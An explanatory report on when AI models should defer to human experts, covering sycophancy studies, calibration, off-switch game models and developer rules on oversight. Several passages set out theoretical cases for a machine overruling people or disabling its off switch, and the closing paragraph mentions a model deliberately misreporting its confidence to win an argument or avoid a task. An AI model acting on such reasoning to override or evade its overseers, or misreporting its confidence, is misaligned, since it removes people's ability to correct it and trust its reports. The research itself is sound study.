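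Yet Gemma also gave too much weight to opposition. When its first answer was hidden, its confidence fell 2.6 times as much after contrary advice as Bayes' rule justifies, while agreement raised its confidence by about the right amount. It did respond to the adviser's stated accuracy, unlike the models that largely ignored an expert's accuracy when deciding whether to ask for help. But it switched answers far too easily. On a two-option question, a model should switch only if the adviser is more likely than the model to be right.

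| Adviser's accuracy | Should switch if its confidence is below | Usually switched if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma usually gave up an answer in which it had 75% confidence when an adviser disagreed, even though that adviser was right only half the time, which is no better than chance on such questions.

Suppose Gemma is 80% confident in an answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall by 17 points, to 63%, and it should keep its answer. If its answer is hidden from it and the fall is 2.6 times as large as it should be, its confidence drops to about 36% and it switches. If its answer is visible, Kumaran and colleagues' figures imply a fall about twice as large as it should be, but also a 21-point boost from seeing the answer. These two errors nearly cancel, leaving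 its confidence at about 67%, close to the correct 63%.

GPT-4o also showed both errors. These models are old and the task is narrow, but the adviser was another language model, so a tendency to please the user cannot fully explain why the models yielded to its advice.

### Users who claim expertise

Sycophancy is agreement with the user regardless of truth. Researchers usually measure it by having a user suggest a wrong answer and counting how often the model accepts it. This count combines cases where the model was sure of its own answer with cases where it was guessing.

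Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, separated them by asking each question 50 or 100 times and then suggesting a new, wrong option. On economics questions, seven models accepted the wrong option 10.1% of the time on average if they had given the same answer in every run, and 37.6% of the time if their answers had varied. For medical diagnoses, the figures were 29.0% and 39.6%. GPT-5.4 abandoned 16.6% of the diagnoses it had given in every run.

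Guo and colleagues call it "pure sycophancy" when a model abandons an answer it had given every time. The term doesn't quite fit, because the prompt only asked the model to consider another option and expressed no belief for it to agree with. The finding still matters to anyone who uses agreement between repeated answers as a measure of confidence, because a model can give the same diagnosis 50 times and drop it when someone mentions an alternative.

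Attributing the suggestion to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists generally made models more likely to accept it. For GPT-5.4, this effect appeared mainly on questions where its answers had varied.

A suggestion also tends to sway a model more when it is attributed to someone of higher rank. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested 11 fairly small models on maths, law and medicine, attributing the same suggestion to people at four levels of expertise. On medical exam questions, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters was right 54.3% of the time without a suggestion. A wrong suggestion from a first-year medical student lowered its accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, and one from a board-certified physician lowered it by 35.6 points. The physician's wrong suggestions also made the model's answers more confident. *A Mechanistic View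 of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports the same ordering by rank in three models.

In all these tests the expert was a third party, but models may react differently when users claim to be experts themselves. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, attributed the same wrong answers either to a "verified source" or to a user who claimed to be a domain expert and "pretty sure". The table shows how many percentage points each attribution added to the rate of wrong answers in five of the eight models they tested.

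| | Verified source | User claiming expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | +79.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | +78.1 | +15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

The three commercial models hardly responded to users' claims of expertise. This is sensible, since anyone can type such a claim, but it also means the models would discount a real dermatologist's. But Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4 accepted many wrong answers from a source that the prompt merely called verified. A physician's mistaken diagnosis might therefore have little effect on such a model if she types it into the chat, but a large effect if it appears in a document marked as verified.

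Newer models can still be very responsive to users. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) compared how often models adopted answers suggested by users and by sources described as trustworthy, such as textbooks. Half the suggestions were wrong answers to questions the model had got right, and half were correct answers to questions it had got wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of the users' suggestions and Claude Opus 5 adopted 21%, although the users claimed no expertise. The multiple-choice format, the deliberately plausible wrong suggestions and the requirement to reply with a single letter may have made yielding more likely than in Kumar and Chopra's test, where models answered trivia questions in their own words.

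Opus 5 is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5 by the usual measure. But it also adopted only 27% of the suggestions from trustworthy sources, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, so it was rejecting many good corrections. Its responses to a trustworthy source and an unsupported user also differed by only 6 points, compared with 20 for Sonnet 5. Instructions intended to reduce sycophancy similarly made models less likely to accept what reliable sources told them.

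Shapira and colleagues found that agreeing with users and deferring to experts and reference works partly share a mechanism in two small open models. When they set to zero 1,000 of the models' billions of weights, chosen only to reduce agreement with users, the models also accepted fewer correct suggestions from experts and reference works. The overlap is incomplete. In three open models, Kumar and Chopra lowered agreement with wrong sources by 64 to 78 percentage points by suppressing an internal signal associated with endorsement by a source. Suppressing the corresponding signal for users lowered that agreement by at most 11 points.

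### Why yielding is not a comparison

Confidence in an answer and sensitivity to disagreement can be wrong independently of each other, so a model can be overconfident and still yield too easily. The earlier odds formula for two-option questions can include both errors. Let $\hat m$ be the model's confidence and $h$ the expert's accuracy. The model keeps its answer when

$$B \cdot \frac{\hat m}{1-\hat m} > \left(\frac{h}{1-h}\right)^{w}$$

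Here $B$ is the boost from the model seeing its own answer, and $w$ is the weight the model gives to opposition. The comparison is accurate only if $B$ and $w$ are both 1 and $\hat m$ equals the model's real chance of being right.

Suppose a model has 90% confidence in its answer, no boost ($B = 1$) and twice the proper weight on opposition ($w = 2$). Its own odds are 9 to 1. A physician who disagrees and is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, but the extra weight raises these to 16 to 1, so the model yields. It does so whether its real accuracy on this kind of question is 70% or 88%. Yielding is correct at 70%, although the model reached that choice through two errors, but at 88% it should have kept its answer.

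How often a model yields is therefore no evidence of how accurately it has compared itself with an expert. A model that compared itself accurately would yield more often when it is wrong than when it is right, and more often to reliable people than to unreliable ones.

### When a label is evidence

Deferring to a label can be reasonable rather than biased. If a model is told only that a person is a dermatologist, the label is evidence, because dermatologists are right about skin diseases more often than other people. Bajaj and Tiganj's invented experts were right only half the time, but the models saw one question at a time and could not detect this. Shapira and colleagues argue more generally that one should judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer proves correct.

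The size of the response can be reasonable too. In Bajaj and Tiganj's reading test, when nine experts gave a wrong answer, Llama 3.3 70B's log-odds shifted towards that answer by 7.97 on average, compared with 3.70 when nine language models gave it. If the nine make their mistakes independently, shifts of that size would be appropriate for experts that are each right 71% of the time and language models that are each right 60% of the time, neither of which is unreasonably high. But real experts share mistakes, which would justify a smaller shift.

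Deference could even have helped the small DeepSeek model. A physician's correct suggestion raised its accuracy from the 54.3% it reached alone to 92.4%, and a wrong one lowered it to 18.7%. If her suggestions were right 80% of the time and her mistakes fell at random, its accuracy would be about 78%. Deferring to her would raise its accuracy as long as she was right more than about 48% of the time. But a model that was right 95% of the time alone would become less accurate by deferring to the same physician so readily, and the expert label is evidence only of her accuracy, not the model's.

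Separating the effect of a source's label from the effect of its reliability requires varying one while holding the other fixed. Bo and colleagues gave the human and the algorithm the same good or bad record in different trials. Shapira and colleagues kept a source's description the same and changed its stated accuracy between 20%, 50% and 90%. All four of their models followed the source more often as its stated accuracy rose. Shapira and colleagues also tested whether models yield just to please the user, by telling the models that only a private grader would see the answer. The user's wrong suggestion had about as much influence as before. This is evidence against simple flattery, but the researchers told the models in both cases that only correctness would count, which may have reduced the incentive to flatter.

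A stricter test would give a specialist and a student the same, longer track record. Suppose the model expects 80% accuracy from specialists and 60% from students, gives each expectation the weight of 20 cases, and then learns that both were right 70% of the time. Its estimates should be 75% and 65% after 20 graded cases, and 72% and 68% after 80. A model that still strongly preferred the specialist after 80 cases would be following the label. After ten cases, as in Bo and colleagues' bets, two-thirds of the original 20-point difference would still be justified.

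## How much weight a model's claim to know better can bear

A model's statement that it knows better than a dermatologist is evidence only if models make such statements more often when they are true. Suppose the two disagree on a question with two possible answers, and the model claims to know better in 90% of the disputes where it is right and 60% of those where the dermatologist is. The claim then multiplies the odds that the model is right by $0.9/0.6 = 1.5$, which raises an even chance to 60%. If the model made the claim in every dispute, the claim would not change the odds.

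The stakes are higher when the model can act on such a claim against the wishes of the people directing it.

### The case for acting on it

One argument that a machine should sometimes overrule people comes from research on keeping machines under human control. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled a robot that can disable its own off switch. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a human, but it is unsure of $U$, which is negative if the action would harm her. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for her. If $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she allows an action worth $U$, waiting beats the better of the other two options by

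$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(E[U],\,0)$$

If the human always decides correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad result. If the robot is already certain of $U$, it learns nothing from her decision, and waiting can only make the result worse if she makes mistakes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then let the human make mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's estimate of $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

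$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

$\pi'$ measures how steeply the human's willingness to allow an action rises with its value, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her judgement, and the second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. Deferring is therefore worth less when the robot is less uncertain or when her decisions depend less on what is good for her. For example, the paper says a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

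A simpler version connects this model to the deferral rule. Suppose an action gains 1 if it is right and loses $L$ if it is wrong. The machine's chance of being right is $m$, and the human judges the proposal correctly with probability $h$ whether it is good or bad. The expected values are

$$\text{act: } m - (1-m)L \qquad\qquad \text{wait: } mh - (1-m)(1-h)L$$

When $L = 1$, waiting is better than acting if $h > m$, which is the deferral rule with a cost of zero. The table gives the values for a human who is right 80% of the time.

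| Machine's real accuracy | Act, $L=1$ | Wait, $L=1$ | Act, $L=4$ | Wait, $L=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

The human stops 80% of the machine's harmful actions and blocks 20% of its good ones. If a wrong action does as much harm as a right one does good, a machine that is right 90% of the time loses 0.10 per action on average by waiting for her to decide, where 1 is the benefit of a right action. If a wrong action does four times as much harm, the machine should wait unless its accuracy is above about 94%. It may be more reliable than the human and still do better by waiting, because the harm she prevents outweighs the good she blocks.

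In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives a series of orders from a human. The value of each action is a weighted sum of its features. Only the human knows the weights, and she sometimes gives a poor order by mistake. The robot can obey every order, or it can use all her orders so far to estimate the weights and choose the action that looks best. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that estimates the weights correctly from the evidence never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that blind obedience is optimal only if the human never errs. When the human is more erratic, the robot can eventually gain more by relying on its estimate, but it needs more orders to do so because each one is poorer evidence of what she wants.

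An AI may also have information that the human lacks. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give the example of a person who wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs an old or a new system, and only the AI knows which system the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Old code | New code |
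|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New system | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the machine always asks first, her best policy is to allow the code only on the new system, which gives an average of 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. Garber and colleagues prove that a machine never needs to defer if it has all the information the human has. They also prove that if it can pass on everything it has observed, nothing is lost by leaving the decision to a rational human. A model that has found a decisive detail in a patient's file can therefore often point it out instead of asking the physician to trust its judgement.

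### When the machine's uncertainty is wrong

All these arguments for overruling people assume that the machine's estimate of its own uncertainty is correct. Suppose the machine in the first table estimates its accuracy at 90% when it is really 70%. With equal stakes, it acts and averages 0.40 per decision, when waiting would have averaged 0.50. If a wrong action scores −4, the same overconfidence does no harm, because the machine still waits. But if its estimate is 99%, it acts and averages −0.50 instead of the 0.32 it would get by waiting.

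A machine can also estimate an action's average value correctly but misjudge how much that value might vary. Suppose an action's value $U$ has an expected value of 1, and the machine can consult a human who always decides correctly. Consulting her gains 0.083 on average if the standard deviation of $U$ is 1, but only 0.004 if it is 0.5. A machine that mistakenly halves a true standard deviation of 1 therefore underestimates the benefit of consulting her by a factor of about 20. If consulting her also reduces the outcome's value by 0.05, the machine will wrongly decide not to consult her.

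Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it more uncertain than that strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced its value to the human, especially when it had many actions to choose from. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that deference also depends on whether the machine has another way to learn what the human wants. If it does, it may prefer to disable the off switch, find out, and then decide.

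Milli and colleagues found that the advantage of disobedience can turn into a loss if the robot's model of the human leaves out a relevant feature. For example, a model might learn a physician's priorities from her prescriptions but consider only each drug's effectiveness and cost. If she avoids doxycycline, a common antibiotic for rosacea, when a patient is pregnant, the model would treat these prescriptions as mistakes and overrule them because it does not account for pregnancy. In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have and sometimes did worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots that considered irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than blindly obedient ones.

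Milli and colleagues also propose a way to detect the problem. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one if it had seen no others. A robot using their recommended estimation method should nearly always follow a first order, so frequent conflicts suggest that its model is missing something. If the robot finds frequent conflicts, it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and didn't worsen them in the long run when none were. It works because it tests the robot against the human's behaviour instead of relying on the robot's own confidence.

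Language models have difficulty judging how uncertain they should be. They are often overconfident on hard questions, and a model trained to predict its own success may predict it less well on a new subject.

### Vouching for oneself

A model that tries to establish its own reliability by checking its own work faces a problem similar to one the philosopher William Alston examined in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). Suppose someone tries to show that eyesight is reliable by listing things they have seen, confirming each one only by looking again, and counting the successes. This test assumes what it is meant to prove. Alston doesn't dismiss the argument entirely, because a person whose eyesight is reliable may be justified in believing its premises. But a believer in crystal balls could use the same argument, so it can't be used to distinguish a reliable source from an unreliable one.

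A model that rereads 100 of its own diagnoses and approves them all is using its own judgment to check its judgment. Running it many times won't expose an error it makes consistently. Comparing the 100 diagnoses with biopsy results can expose such an error, because the biopsies don't depend on the model.

Even then, somebody has to decide whether the next patient resembles those in the record. A model with an excellent record on adults may treat a child as just another case. If the model alone judges whether its record applies, we are again relying partly on its own judgment of its competence. Someone else should therefore define the kinds of case that the record covers before the dispute arises.

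Kruger and Dunning's argument about skill and self-judgement suggests that a model that is weak in dermatology may also be bad at recognising a better diagnosis. Besides comparing self-ratings with scores, they tested the argument more directly. In one study, they gave some participants a short lesson in logic, and the weakest performers then judged their earlier answers more accurately and lowered their estimates of their own ability. In another, weak performers on a grammar test saw the answers of better ones and still did not lower their estimates. A model that reads a specialist's correct diagnosis might likewise fail to revise its own.

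This argument applies equally to the people directing the model. A physician who rejects a correct diagnosis may lack the skill to recognise it, so the argument doesn't show whether the physician or the model should defer. It is also weaker when checking an answer is easier than producing one, as when software runs tests on a program. Comparing checked track records doesn't require expertise, because a clerk who knows nothing about skin disease can count how often each party's diagnosis matched the biopsy. But track records give only averages, so deciding whom to trust on a particular question may still require a useful confidence signal.

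### Setting the dispute aside

In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends splitting a restaurant bill. Each works out the shares in their head, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Both have been equally accurate in the past. Christensen argues that each should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely to be right. The friend who got $43 should not conclude that the other made a mistake just because the other's answer isn't $43, since that assumes the disputed answer is correct. Each friend has to judge both people's reliability on grounds independent of the dispute.

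Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) shows that someone who treats each disagreement as evidence of the other person's error could conclude that they have the better track record without ever learning a correct answer. For example, if a model and a physician answer 100 two-option questions with independent errors, and the model counts every disagreement as the physician's mistake, the model could conclude that it is more accurate without checking any of the answers.

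| Real accuracy, model and physician | Questions on which they agree | Score the model would give itself | Score the model would give her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 74 | 100% | 74% |
| 60% and 95% | 59 | 100% | 59% |

The weaker model finds the larger gap in its own favour, although the physician in the second row is nearly always right.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly argued in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005) that when only one of two people who disagree has reasoned correctly from the evidence, that person is entitled to keep their view. He objected that requiring both to revise their views equally ignores the quality of their reasoning. Kelly may be right about what it is rational to believe. But a model that has reasoned badly can be just as confident as one that has reasoned well, so the people directing it can't apply his advice unless they can assess the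 reasoning themselves.

Independent ratings of both parties can still favor the one with the better record. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, the system was right in 78% of the decisions that only one party got right. Under the principle, a model with such a record may rely on this figure in a new case of the same kind, but may not raise it to 95% because the physician's answer looks wrong to it. The model may still use a new reason that others can check, such as a laboratory result the physician has overlooked.

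Elga points out a limit to this approach. In a dispute about abortion, the two sides usually disagree about so many related questions that, once they set these aside, they have little left to judge each other by. A model and a research director may be in a similar position if they disagree both about which experiment to run next and about which past experiments were worth running.

A user can also accept that a model is probably right without letting it decide. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that users should treat even a more accurate system's output as one reason among others, not as a replacement for their own judgement. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) bases the decision to delegate on a system's alignment and reach as well as its accuracy. A hospital's model might predict recovery times better than any physician but still choose treatments badly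 because it gives too much weight to keeping stays short.

### Questions without a trusted answer key

A model's checked record is only as reliable as the answers used to check it. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and programming tools, got 49 right. The researchers initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. After the corrections, the model's answer was right in every one of these cases. The official solution to the one problem it failed involved some play on the wording of the question.

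A person who trusted the original key would have underrated the model and overrated the specialists, who would have scored 100% on their own solutions. Suppose a key is right 95% of the time, the model is right 98% of the time, and their errors are independent, but they never give the same wrong answer. The model's measured accuracy would be $0.95 \times 0.98 = 93.1\%$. It would disagree with the key on 6.9% of the questions, and it would be right in 71% of those disagreements.

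But the same model was also wrong in some of its disputes with the specialists. In a run without web access, it failed three additional problems, wrongly rejecting two of them as unsolvable. Nobody could have told these false objections from the valid corrections by reading the model's answers alone, so the specialists had to go back to the calculations. Because the researchers looked more closely at answers that differed from the key, they could have missed cases where the model and a specialist made the same mistake, perhaps by taking a faulty formula from the same paper. Such cases are probably rare when the answers are numerical and hard to guess.

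Going back to the calculation works because the specialists can recognise the right answer once they look for the error. In mathematics, software can sometimes do the checking, and once it has checked every step of a proof, the model's confidence in the proof no longer matters. Chandra and colleagues count the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, among those that AI agents have solved, and OpenAI published a formal proof with its solution.

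Judgements about how to do research have no comparable check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes 129 moments when one of the company's researchers, working with its model Claude, took a direction that proved to be a detour. Researchers showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared each model's suggestion with the human's choice. It preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) in 51% of cases and the one from Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) in 64%.

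This comes close to a direct comparison of a model's judgement with that of real experts, but Anthropic warns that it isn't like for like, because it picked moments when the human's choice could have been better. If these detours made up a fifth of all decisions, and the model's suggestion were better in 64% of them but in only 20% of the rest, it would be better in just 29% overall. The judge could see how the session turned out, which gives the comparison some outside evidence. But it could see only what followed from the human's choice, and had to guess what would have followed from the model's. A Claude judge may also favour the kind of plan a Claude model proposes. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone, because selecting the human's worse moments helped both models.

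Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads, published in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, also relies on ratings by its own models. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents. Claude examined how people and models had carried them out, and a separate Claude rated the degree of automation.

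Having a second copy do the rating guards against some careless errors, but not against a bias that both copies share. If Claude tends to give itself credit for decisions that an engineer made, the examination and the rating may both contain the error. If the bias stayed constant, some of the growth since February could still be real, though the level would be wrong. To check for bias, people who didn't know the model's ratings could rate a random sample of the tasks. With 200 tasks, the standard error of a share near 26% would be about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large bias.

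Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data and have them monitor such figures. The evaluation organisation METR has already studied a related question, how far AI is speeding up the company's research, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR reports that much of this evidence allowed several interpretations. An outside assessment is better than a model's opinion of its own work, but readers can't check the redacted evidence.

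### What developers ask of their models

Developers' published rules mostly separate what a model may believe from what it may do. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the character and behaviour it wants Claude to have. Under this constitution, Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight of AI during the current phase of development. Claude may disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not use deception or sabotage to resist correction. According to The Decoder, Anthropic puts this kind of safety above ethics for now because current models can make mistakes.

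The constitution does not require Claude to assume that it is wrong. It allows that Claude may be confident, and even correct, that people would agree with it if they had the same evidence, but it asks Claude to be a system that people can trust on the evidence they actually have. That fits the argument for independent grounds, since confidence that nobody else can check gives other people little reason to hand over control. The constitution also asks Claude to convey exactly as much confidence as it has, even where the evidence conflicts with an official body's position.

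The October version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out rules for OpenAI's models, tells them to follow the instructions of users and developers except in certain categories, such as requests that would cause serious harm. To limit the damage from mistakes, it asks them to express uncertainty, stay within bounds and give users the information they need to decide for themselves. It ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong one. Abstaining therefore ranks above being wrong, unlike in the tests that score both as zero. But the Model Spec sets no penalty for wrong answers that a model could use to work out how sure it must be before answering.

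Rules that keep people in charge can lead to worse decisions when the model really is better. In the earlier table, with equal stakes, waiting for the human loses 0.10 per decision if the machine is 90% accurate and gains the same amount if it is 70% accurate. A developer who can't tell which machine it has built should make it wait unless the better one is more likely. When a wrong action loses 4, waiting is better with either machine. If the machine's accuracy is instead either 99% or 70%, with the same penalty, waiting loses 0.17 with the better machine and gains 0.82 with the worse one, so the developer should let the machine act only if it is more than 83% likely to be the better one. A long checked record on the same kind of decision could justify that much confidence, and the case for waiting on those decisions would then be weak.

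A model that never acts against instructions can still mislead the people who give them. Sun and colleagues found that seeing a model's answer made people more accurate but also more overconfident, so a model's duty to express uncertainty matters even when a physician makes the final choice. Anthropic acknowledges that training may not always produce the behaviour its constitution describes, so writing this duty down doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. A model might also deliberately misreport its confidence, for example to win an argument or avoid a task.
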